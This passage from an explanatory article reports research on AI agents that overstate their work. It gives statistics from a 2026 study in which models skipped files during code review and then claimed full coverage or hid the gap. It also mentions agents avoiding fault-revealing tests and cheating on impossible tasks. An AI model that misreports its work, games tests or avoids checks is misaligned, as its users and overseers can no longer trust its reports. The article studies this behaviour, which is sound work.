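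Training may have affected $d$ as well as $r$. Greenblatt suspects, with less confidence, that agents avoid tests that might expose faults because failed tests were associated with low rewards in training. An agent could then be unaware of a fault because it had learned not to look for one. To test this, researchers could have a model search for the same kinds of fault in its own work and in another agent's. If it found fewer in its own, a general lack of skill at finding them would not explain the difference.

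### Newer models and Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave the behaviour about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance of being virtually eliminated. The forecasts apply to tasks that are as demanding for newer models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and similarly hard to check. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree.

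It had not been eliminated by September. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in together, and one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed full coverage or failed to disclose the gap. The table shows five of the models:

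| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs with a misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% |

If a reader assumes that a review is complete unless the report mentions a gap, apparent coverage across all 12 models exceeds real coverage by about 55 percentage points (0.679 × 0.804). Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

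Reviewing code is ordinary software work, and a program can check whether an agent opened a file. Agents can therefore overstate their work even when the task is familiar and the claim is easy to check. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed earlier false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

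These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough review and found that simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. In the real conversations that Yang and colleagues sampled, 37% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. These claims included miscounts and faulty technical explanations as well as overstated success. Neither study compares the newer models with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much the behaviour has declined.

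Some newer models behave better on small tasks. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. Greenblatt had cited a cheating rate of about 20% for Claude Mythos Preview on a different set of impossible tasks. But he saw the worst behaviour on work near the limit of a model's abilities, and a palindrome checker is well within Opus 5.5's abilities. A fair test of his forecasts would give each generation of models tasks that are hard for it.
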